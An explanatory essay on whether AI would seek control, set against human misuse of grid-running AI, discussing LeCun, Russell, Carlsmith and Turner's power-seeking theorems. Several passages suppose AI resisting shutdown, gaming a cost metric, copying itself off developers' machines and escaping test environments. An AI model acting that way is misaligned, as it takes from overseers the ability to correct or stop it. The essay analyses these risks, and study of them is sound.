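# Could a superintelligent AI take over the world? AI that seeks control, compared with people misusing AI that runs power grids

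## What do AI takeover and human misuse of AI mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Misuse of AI is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a hacker using an AI model to help attack a power grid. Researchers, AI companies and governments worry about both. In public debate, though, people often argue that an AI will not want to rule anybody, so the real danger is the people who will misuse it.

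Versions of that argument were common in opinion pages in the autumn of 2026. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) replied that any AI powerful enough to threaten the species would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. He saw a much higher risk in AI that people train for destructive missions. He seems to be less worried than most people. In a September poll he cites, 64% of about 2,300 people thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though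 critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI.

Other columnists agreed with him about where the danger lies. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, attributed the fear of a machine uprising to a habit of crediting machines with human emotions and drives. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, told readers to worry about the humans. That view is at least ten years old. The researcher Love (2016) wrote in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence* that if machines ever come for us, "they will likely be sent by other humans". Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, combined this warning about humans with the point about crediting machines with human drives.

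### Two claims in one sentence

The argument makes two predictions: that a very capable AI will have no motive to seek control, and that some people will use AI to do great harm. Either could be true or false regardless of the other. People could still misuse AI that did exactly what its users asked, perhaps more easily, since an obedient system carries out harmful orders as readily as good ones. An AI could also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, even if no person meant any harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AI with the wrong goals poses catastrophic risks, and that AI with the right goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people.

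The premise of the popular argument therefore supports its conclusion less than it seems to. Proof that AI will never seek control would rule out AI takeover, but it wouldn't show how large the danger from human misuse is. Judging which danger is greater requires evidence on both.

Versions of the prediction about machines also conflict. Cashmore predicts machines with no drives at all, while Franzen predicts that a superior AI would value humanity's continued existence, which requires it to have at least one preference. Evidence that AI systems pursue goals would therefore count against Cashmore's prediction but not Franzen's. Franzen also argues that even if an AI did turn hostile, people could fight back with the help of comparably powerful AIs. That claim needs separate evidence because it concerns the AIs' strength rather than their motives.

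Hiltzik argues that everything people attribute to an AI comes, at some level, from human activity. OpenAI's systems broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 because OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards to see what would happen. He may well be right about whom to blame, but he is describing negligence, and a negligent person does not intend the harm that follows. Love allowed for this when he wrote that machines threaten us only when humans direct them "by malice or through carelessness", and his own example shows how much carelessness can include. He imagines an AI in charge of the US nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, the power grid briefly collapses, and the AI infers a Soviet attack. The President orders it, in a shaky voice, to stand down. The AI treats the shaking as a sign of coercion and launches. Love fairly classes this as incompetence, but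 a reader who hears "the danger is people" will probably picture criminals and hostile states. The story includes neither, and the AI in it overrides a human order.

### What the terms cover

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. None exists, and even people who plan for very powerful AI tend to plan for something less capable. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at the human level, but they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

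AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input, already exist. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment from February 2026, found that agents could complete a variety of software engineering tasks with limited human oversight. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report concluded that agents could not yet manage the range of complex tasks and the long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. The policy institute IISD highlights another of the report's findings, that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. Agents have improved quickly since February and now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their uneven performance is a better sign of how far they remain from superintelligence. An agent can outdo nearly every human specialist in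 one field and still be unreliable in another, whereas a superintelligence would by definition be far ahead of humans in almost every field.

An AI takeover means that AI gains lasting control, and intelligence matters only as a means to that. A superintelligence that did what people asked would not have taken over. Less capable systems might conceivably gain control if there were enough of them in the right places. Because the control must last, a blackout that ends with engineers back in charge is not a takeover, whatever caused it.

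Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users want. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as cases where the AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", and they separate this from a mistake, in which the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include an AI that acts as if by instinct on a bias it learned in training, and one that training has led to treat some harmful action as good. The definition doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Other writers usually use "accident" to mean a mistake in this sense, though some also use it for misalignment. AI-originated risk, which means harm from an AI acting in ways that no person asked for or intended, includes both misalignment and mistakes.

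### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of a power grid store almost no electricity, so power stations have to supply as much as customers are using at every moment. The frequency of the current should stay very close to 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when there is too little supply to meet demand and rises when there is too much. Automatic controls at the power stations correct small changes within seconds. Over minutes and hours, control-room operators, with the help of software, tell stations to produce more or less and prepare for a cold morning or an evening peak.

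When a power line carries too much current, protective devices switch it off before it burns. This saves the line but pushes its load onto neighbouring ones. If those overload and switch off in turn, a local fault can spread across a region, and engineers have to restore the balance between supply and demand piece by piece before everyone has power again.

The machinery that does all this depends on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, describe it as a set of layers in guidance they wrote in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries. Sensors and switches sit at the bottom, in contact with the physical process. Above them are programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that directly operate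 machinery. Supervisory systems then gather the readings and let operators monitor and control the process. Business networks, used for ordinary office computing, are at the top. A fault in the lower layers can move equipment and injure people, while a fault in an office network may lose data or money.

AI can be used at any layer. The agencies describe predictive models as mostly used in the lower layers and language models as mostly used in the business networks. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions and write that humans remain responsible for physical safety.

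### Where AI can enter a blackout

In December 2023, CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, divided AI risks to critical infrastructure into three categories according to the role AI plays. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, describes the categories. In an attack using AI, someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical or digital attack, for instance by tricking staff into giving away sensitive information. In an attack targeting AI systems, the attacker manipulates AI that is part of the infrastructure into doing damage. A failure in AI design and implementation needs no attacker. The system malfunctions or behaves in unintended ways because of how people planned, built or ran it.

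The department repeated the division in a framework released in November 2024. The framework was voluntary, and according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), no comprehensive regulation covered the subject at the time. The law firm Morrison Foerster connects this with a generally less restrictive approach in American AI policy.

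These categories are sensible for a utility deciding what to protect, but they don't show how large each risk is. GAO reviewed the 17 assessments that federal agencies produced by early 2024 and found that none had measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. The agencies had only 90 days to complete them. The categories also don't account for motive. An AI that pursued its own goal against its operators' wishes would count as a failure in design and implementation, as would badly tested software. The International AI Safety Report, as summarized by IISD, similarly groups possible loss of control with ordinary unreliability under malfunctions. A tally of AI "failures" under either scheme would therefore provide very little evidence about whether AI systems seek power.

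Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, sort harms by how they come about. They start from the already common division between misuse, where people use AI unethically and often with malice, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in unintended ways. They object that this division covers only the last step before the harm, the person who abused the system or the system that went wrong. They add structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation so that even competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as designed and were not misused. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted.

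They propose imagining that one person had behaved differently and checking whether the risk goes away. They apply this test to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A more careful engineer might have helped, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

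### One blackout, four causes

Suppose a region of two million people loses power at six o'clock on a January evening and gets it back the next afternoon. The same lines could go dead because the AI that runs the grid is seeking control or because a person is misusing it.

| Cause of the blackout | Who intended the harm? | Homeland Security's category | Misuse or AI-originated? |
|---|---|---|---|
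| An intruder attacks the grid with help from an AI model | The intruder | Attack using AI | Misuse |
| A person commandeers the AI that helps to run the grid | That person | Attack targeting AI systems | Misuse |
| The grid's AI overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs repair | Nobody | Failure in design and implementation | AI-originated (mistake) |
| The grid's AI cuts the region off to serve an end that its operators oppose | No person | Failure in design and implementation | AI-originated (misalignment) |

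When someone takes control of a power grid's AI, the attacker may have no AI of their own, and the utility's system may be well aligned. The system causes a blackout because it acts on the orders or false information it receives, so it is not clear that better alignment would have prevented the blackout.

The overloaded line is an example from Shah and colleagues. Someone may be to blame for it, perhaps a manager who put off the inspection, but no one intended a blackout. Shah and colleagues leave such mistakes out of their plan because, they argue, testing and other standard safety engineering already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for an AI's mistakes.

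The last row is the contested one. An AI might disconnect a region that is expensive to supply because training rewarded it for a low reported running cost, even though its instructions forbid exactly that. No person intended the harm, but it is disputed whether the AI did. On Shah and colleagues' broad notion of knowing, it knowingly went against its developers. Cashmore would presumably answer that a machine has no real intentions. Either way, this case differs in practice from the overloaded line, because a complete maintenance record would have prevented that mistake, while this AI already had the information it needed and acted against it. It is still not a takeover, because the operators restore the power and shut the system down. It would become part of a takeover only if the AI could stop them.

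People in a blackout could not tell the four cases apart, and control room operators might not be able to do so quickly either. A commandeered AI and a misaligned one would look especially alike, since in both cases the order would come from the grid's own system. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log an AI's decisions under an identity distinct from that of any human user or ordinary machine, which would at least give investigators a starting point.

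They might also find more than one cause. Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to be mixtures, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself off its developer's computers. Any case in the table may also have a structural cause of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. If the utility gave its AI more control than its engineers thought wise because every competitor had already done so, catching the intruder or retraining the AI would leave another blackout about as likely as before.

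## Why do some researchers expect AI to have no motive to seize control?

An AI would need a goal of its own to black out a region against its operators' wishes. Many researchers doubt that AI will ever have one. The best-known argument for their view is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay by Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador in Scientific American. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Zador is a neuroscientist, and much of the essay is about animals.

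### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to learn and to use what one has learned to reach a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals, it came from natural selection. Animals that survived and bred left descendants, so even the simplest animals have survival instincts. Our ancestors were social and often violent primates, and intelligence also helped individuals gain rank and leave more offspring. This is why people tend to equate intelligence with the wish to dominate.

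Unlike animals, AI systems never had to survive and reproduce, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. On this view, an AI would try to dominate people only if somebody built that drive into it.

LeCun and Zador use examples from animals to argue that intelligence does not necessarily bring a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* describes a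 later post in which LeCun repeated this point, saying that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

LeCun and Zador are much more worried about people misusing AI than about AI seeking control. They list weaponisation by bad actors among the real risks, and write that AI "can (and almost certainly will) be weaponized". If armies of superintelligent robots ever fight a third world war, LeCun and Zador expect humans to command them.

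The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues, in a passage quoted by the website Human Progress, that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". He cites women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without that defect. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including one in which an AI consumes human bodies to make paperclips.

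The letter also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good reason to expect this to stop just below the human level. Alexander's argument is stronger. Pinker doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially, and by 2026 it was solving famous open problems in mathematics. But this dispute is about ability, and Pinker could still be right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, even if he is wrong about how intelligent AI will become.

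### Rank is not the same as control

The elephants and orangutans support the claim that intelligence alone produces no urge to dominate, but they are less useful as evidence that AI won't take over. Dominance among elephants means rank over other elephants, while a takeover means control, and one species can control another's future without caring about rank. For example, people who clear the orangutans' forest do it to plant oil palms, not to gain rank over orangutans.

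Pinker's example has a similar gap, which Human Progress points out in a footnote to an essay that supports him. Women may be less inclined to conquest than men, but they still have an instinct for self-preservation and will not let other people rewrite their goals. An AI like this would not set out to conquer anyone, but it might well object to being switched off.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens by quoting a scenario that also lacks the motive Pinker attacks, a lust for domination. The scenario comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then exterminates humanity because it finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment". There may be plenty wrong with that story, but the AI in it kills people because they are in the way of its other goals.

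### The coffee machine

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments in which several well-known researchers argued about the 2019 essay after LeCun posted it online. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, offered a toy problem in the form of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step and each action leads to outcomes with given probabilities and rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button.

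Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the machine off. The machine's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 − *c* if it presses the button, where *c* is the reward it loses by pressing. Pressing is better whenever *c* is smaller than *p*. In Russell's version *c* is 0, so pressing is better if there is any chance that the human will switch the machine off.

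The coffee machine in this model does not fear death or want to rule. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which the machine has only because it helps with the final goal of delivering coffee. Pinker's phrase "intelligent tool" implies that a tool has no desires. The coffee machine has none in any ordinary sense, but it would still try to stay on because it selects the actions that score best. Human Progress argues more carefully that an intelligence could understand things without having overarching ends or striving for anything. Such a system may be possible, but the AI agents that companies sell to carry out long tasks are not like this.

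Three of the five answers LeCun gave Russell concern motive. The other two, about who would win a fight, were that even a very intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack and that a specialised machine could defeat a rogue one.

LeCun pointed out that once the coffee has arrived, the machine has no more reason to stay on and anyone can turn it off. This argument doesn't cover jobs that never finish, such as balancing supply and demand on a power grid. For those, he relied on designers building in safeguards, just as carmakers fit brakes because cars would kill people without them. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding more terms later.

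In the arithmetic above, a safeguard term raises *c*. If the penalty for switching off the human exceeds the value of the coffee, the machine will never press the button, however likely the interruption. LeCun is therefore right that a designer can repair Russell's machine, but this penalty applies only to the button. Zador argued that a robot would have no need to kill anyone, and suggested that an all-powerful one could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. A designer would also have to penalise building the forcefield, locking the door and talking the human out of switching the robot off. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe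 enough.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, again citing the orangutans. The toy model only partly supports this. The machine's reason to press the button is worth *p*, so when interruption is unlikely the reason is weak and a small penalty will outweigh it. When interruption is nearly certain, the reason is almost as strong as the goal of getting the coffee.

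### Who gets to correct the mistake?

LeCun, who worked for Facebook at the time, used the company as an example of how people fix a bad objective. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said the example supported his own argument, because intelligent people had still given the wrong objective to a platform that was very powerful, though not especially intelligent.

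I find it hard to read the episode as a clear win for either of them.

People chose a bad objective for the platform, as Russell feared, and then changed it, as LeCun expected. They could change it because the platform did nothing to stop them. A machine with a reason to keep its objective might try to stop them, so the correction LeCun relies on might fail. LeCun did not think anyone would build such a machine by accident, and wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such."

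Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, summed up the disagreement as whether people can handle misalignment. He suspected that a 99.9% probability of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He also raised a worry the others had hardly discussed, that even if safeguards work, someone stupid or greedy for power may release a dangerous AI without them. That AI need not be superintelligent. This worry blurs the popular contrast between machines and people, because the claim that AI won't seek control unless people build in that motive is not very reassuring if some people would like to build it in.

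### Would trade and law serve an AI better?

Other sceptics accept that an AI may have goals but argue that conquest would be a poor way to reach them. Zador noted that killing people is risky for any robot that is not omnipotent, because people will retaliate or build protector robots that are at least as well armed. LeCun compared AI with people and corporations, whose behaviour societies have shaped through law for millennia. The threat of punishment, for example, gives a person the instrumental goal of not stealing. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that a shared law, which keeps the peace and allows trade, matters more than whether machines share human values.

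All of these considerations raise *c*, the cost of pressing the button, but they do not remove the reason to press it. How much they raise *c* depends on how strong the two sides are. Economists can show that a party that is worse at everything may still gain from trade and have something to offer. This makes trade better than not dealing at all, but not better than taking what the other side has when *c* is low.

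Law has the same weakness. LeCun conceded that attempts to restrain corporations and governments occasionally fail, and he called this a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI. If laws are least reliable against the most powerful parties, they would offer the least protection against an AI more powerful than any of them. The argument that law can restrain AI is much stronger for the AI agents of 2026, which depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs.

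### Building in obedience

Human Progress argues that designers can avoid the problem entirely by giving AI goals that are conditional and limited in time. The goals of people and animals persist from one situation to the next, but a designed goal can apply only while the AI is running and always be subject to further instructions. Designers could also set the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. The example is a chess program, which in a loose sense has the goal of winning but never resists being switched off a move before checkmate.

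The chess program is a weaker example than it looks. It models only the board and pieces, so it cannot represent being unplugged or plan to prevent it. A general-purpose agent that reads its operators' messages can represent its own shutdown, so the program's lack of resistance is little evidence of what the agent would do. The no-resistance clause is more promising, but someone has to define resistance, which raises the problems of the forcefield and the locked door again.

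Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's own design. A "world model" predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action, and a cost module then expresses the predicted result as a single number, the system's level of discomfort. Part of that module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and training cannot alter it. Another part learns to predict future costs. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost, takes the first action, and can then repeat the process.

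Yann LeCun calls his approach objective-driven AI. In August 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as its two main guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists more basic rules he would add, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. Hinton thinks keeping AI permanently subservient will not work and wants it to care for people as a mother cares for a child. LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own.

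This argument is quite different from the 2019 essay, which offered the reassurance that AI would have no drives. Now the reassurance is that engineers will give AI the right drives, which LeCun himself calls the equivalent of instincts. Those drives might work, but the fact that AI didn't evolve is no longer a reason to feel reassured.

In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which sets out his full design, LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could include counterparts of pain and hunger, such as a low battery, and perhaps curiosity. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, argues that each of these gives the robot a reason to seek control. If a low battery raises this cost and people might not recharge it, the robot does better by securing its own power supply. Byrnes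 argues that removing hunger and pain would not be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to the same problem.

Byrnes doubts that the proposed empathy would outweigh such reasons. He imagines engineers training a network to score video for human joy and praise, and an AI that gets the highest score by keeping people strapped to beds on a heroin drip. He had to guess how LeCun would build the empathy term, so this example counts against only one version of it. The point about the battery doesn't depend on a guess, because LeCun's own paper lists low energy reserves as a cost.

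LeCun has not become more worried. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), published in *Daedalus*, he expects AI to remain a tool for a long time, with scientists directing it much as a supervisor directs a doctoral student. He says that "we will still be their boss" even if AI is better at solving problems. In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the environments were leaky. That may be a fair criticism of the companies, but Russell's coffee machine also does exactly what someone asked, by means that nobody wanted.

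Some of LeCun's recent reassurances concern ability instead of motive. In Seoul that month, he called AI taking over the world science fiction because current AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That reason will no longer hold if AI becomes smart enough, and LeCun says in *Daedalus* that machines will undoubtedly match human intelligence in all domains at some point. In an April lecture at Brown, he complained that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). His remedy is the world model, which should make an agent less likely to blunder but would also let it foresee that somebody was about to switch it off.

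### What training might supply instead

AI did not evolve, but developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people, who did evolve. The text includes many characters who cling to life, lie and scheme for power.

In a reply to Bengio quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun calls language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Bengio has a similar worry, and in *Introducing LawZero* he proposes replacing AI that learns to imitate or please people, including sociopaths, with AI that only tries to understand them, as a psychologist can study a sociopath without behaving like one. Human Progress concedes that models can slip into role-play that works just like deception, and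 advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

A model that imitates power-seeking people doesn't necessarily share their drive for power. The text it learns from also contains loyal servants and people who resign gracefully, and it can imitate them too. Human Progress therefore regards a model's scheming as a response to its immediate situation, not a sign of a stable disposition. This makes a lasting ambition to rule less likely, but an agent with access to real machinery could do harm even if it schemed only briefly.

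In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is somewhat like natural selection, which favoured survival because animals must survive to breed. Reinforcement learning would favour staying switched on or gathering resources if that raised the score on the tasks developers chose, but it could equally favour giving way to people if that scored well.

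Human Progress expects the second result and compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people breed the friendly and obedient ones. The comparison is good, but breeders can select only for traits they can observe. A grid AI rewarded for reporting low running costs will learn to report low costs, and its developers may mistake this for good behaviour. Human Progress also accepts that its argument would fail if AI systems competed and reproduced without human supervision, and suggests that self-replicating AI should probably be banned for that reason.

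LeCun and Zador have good reason to say that intelligence does not bring an inborn drive to survive or to rule. Anyone who expects a machine to fear death, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is probably expecting a human trait. But they do not rule out a derived reason to survive, which a machine would have if it were given a job and worked out that it could not finish if it were switched off. LeCun told Russell that he fully understood this, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligence yet foolish enough to give it a moronic objective with no safeguards.

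## Does almost any goal give an AI a reason to seek power?

Russell's coffee machine resists shutdown because of its one goal. People who fear an AI takeover usually argue more broadly that almost any goal would give a capable AI a reason to stay switched on and gather power. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to improve itself, protect itself from harm, keep others from modifying its goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

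The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He wrote that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, lists the five that Bostrom named: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would help, and people might switch the AI off, so it has some reason to take the computers and keep people away from the switch.

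Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) illustrates the thesis with a program that plays to lose at chess. More intelligence will make the program better at losing, but it won't change its goal to winning or relieving poverty. The thesis counts against Franzen's view that a superior AI will value humanity because it is so intelligent. LeCun, Zador and Pinker should be able to accept the thesis, but they infer that AI will have whatever goals people give it, while Bostrom infers that nobody can rely on intelligence to correct a bad goal.

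The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and particular goals could still go together in practice. Gallow adds that an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. So the thesis removes one reason to feel safe, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a real AI's goals to be strange.

### Carlsmith's six premises

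Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed these ideas into a six-step argument about the period up to 2070. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. The table shows the probability he gave each premise in 2021, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

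| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
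| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are his own judgments. When he used low and then high probabilities for the same six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that the method could mislead, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to come out as less likely. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips one of the premises, which makes the product of the six probabilities a lower bound.

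These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. The first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, because AI agents are already on sale. If we accept both, Carlsmith's other four probabilities multiply to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the middle of the argument, which relies on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith expects an AI with flawed objectives to seek power because power is useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition". For the same reason, designers may struggle to find a useful objective that gives an AI no interest in power.

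### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove that power is useful for nearly every objective. They cite the disagreement between LeCun and Russell, and wanted to find out whether the worry about power comes only from attributing human instincts to machines. Like Russell, they used a Markov decision process, with a reward for each state the agent can be in.

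They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, pick a reward function at random, which means deciding at random how much reward each state is worth. Work out the most reward that a perfect player could collect from this state onwards. Then do the same for many other reward functions and take the average. In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

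Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a shutdown state has a power of 0.5, because the agent can collect only that state's reward, which averages 0.5. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either for ever, its power is 0.67, the average of the higher of two such random numbers.

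There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition too. Turner and colleagues start with one reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. They count an option as better for most reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, the option is better than the alternative under at least as many of these shuffled versions as it is worse.

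The proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single state that the agent can keep for ever, and another leads to a room with two such states. If the rewards make the small room better, swapping the reward of its one state with the reward of a state in the large room makes the large room better. Every shuffle of the rewards that favours the small room therefore has a partner that favours the large one. Some shuffles favour the large room both before and after the swap, so more shuffles favour the large room than the small one.

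Shutdown leaves an agent with the fewest options, since it can do nothing and can never leave that state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. This result applies to agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future, and an agent that cares only about the next step has no such tendency.

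Gaining power is sometimes a waste of time, so the theorem is not true merely by definition. In one of the paper's examples, the more powerful route can lead to any of three lasting states, while a more direct route can lead to only two of them. With random rewards, the more powerful route is best only one time in three, when the extra state is the most valuable.

Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Real systems rarely make perfect choices and seldom see everything that matters. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that similar results hold without perfect choices. They apply to a wide range of decision-makers that could be redirected towards other outcomes, including any whose choices depend on the expected value of those outcomes. The original results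 also count every shuffling of rewards equally. This makes sense if nobody knows anything about the AI's goals, but, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### One shutdown state, or ten harmless ones

Suppose the AI that runs a power grid can end up in any of six states and stay there for ever. It is shut down in one and running in different ways in the other five. Each state has an independent random value from the same range, and the AI is patient enough that only the final state matters. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so the AI will avoid shutdown five times in six.

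Shuffling six different values among six states gives the same answer. Of the 720 possible arrangements, 120 put the highest value on shutdown and the other 600 put it on a different state.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) proposes replacing the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and all it does there is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, they make up ten of the grid AI's fifteen options, so the best option is in Dreamland two times in three. Dreamland also gives the AI more power by Turner and colleagues' measure, because the best of ten random values averages 0.91, while the best of five averages only 0.83.

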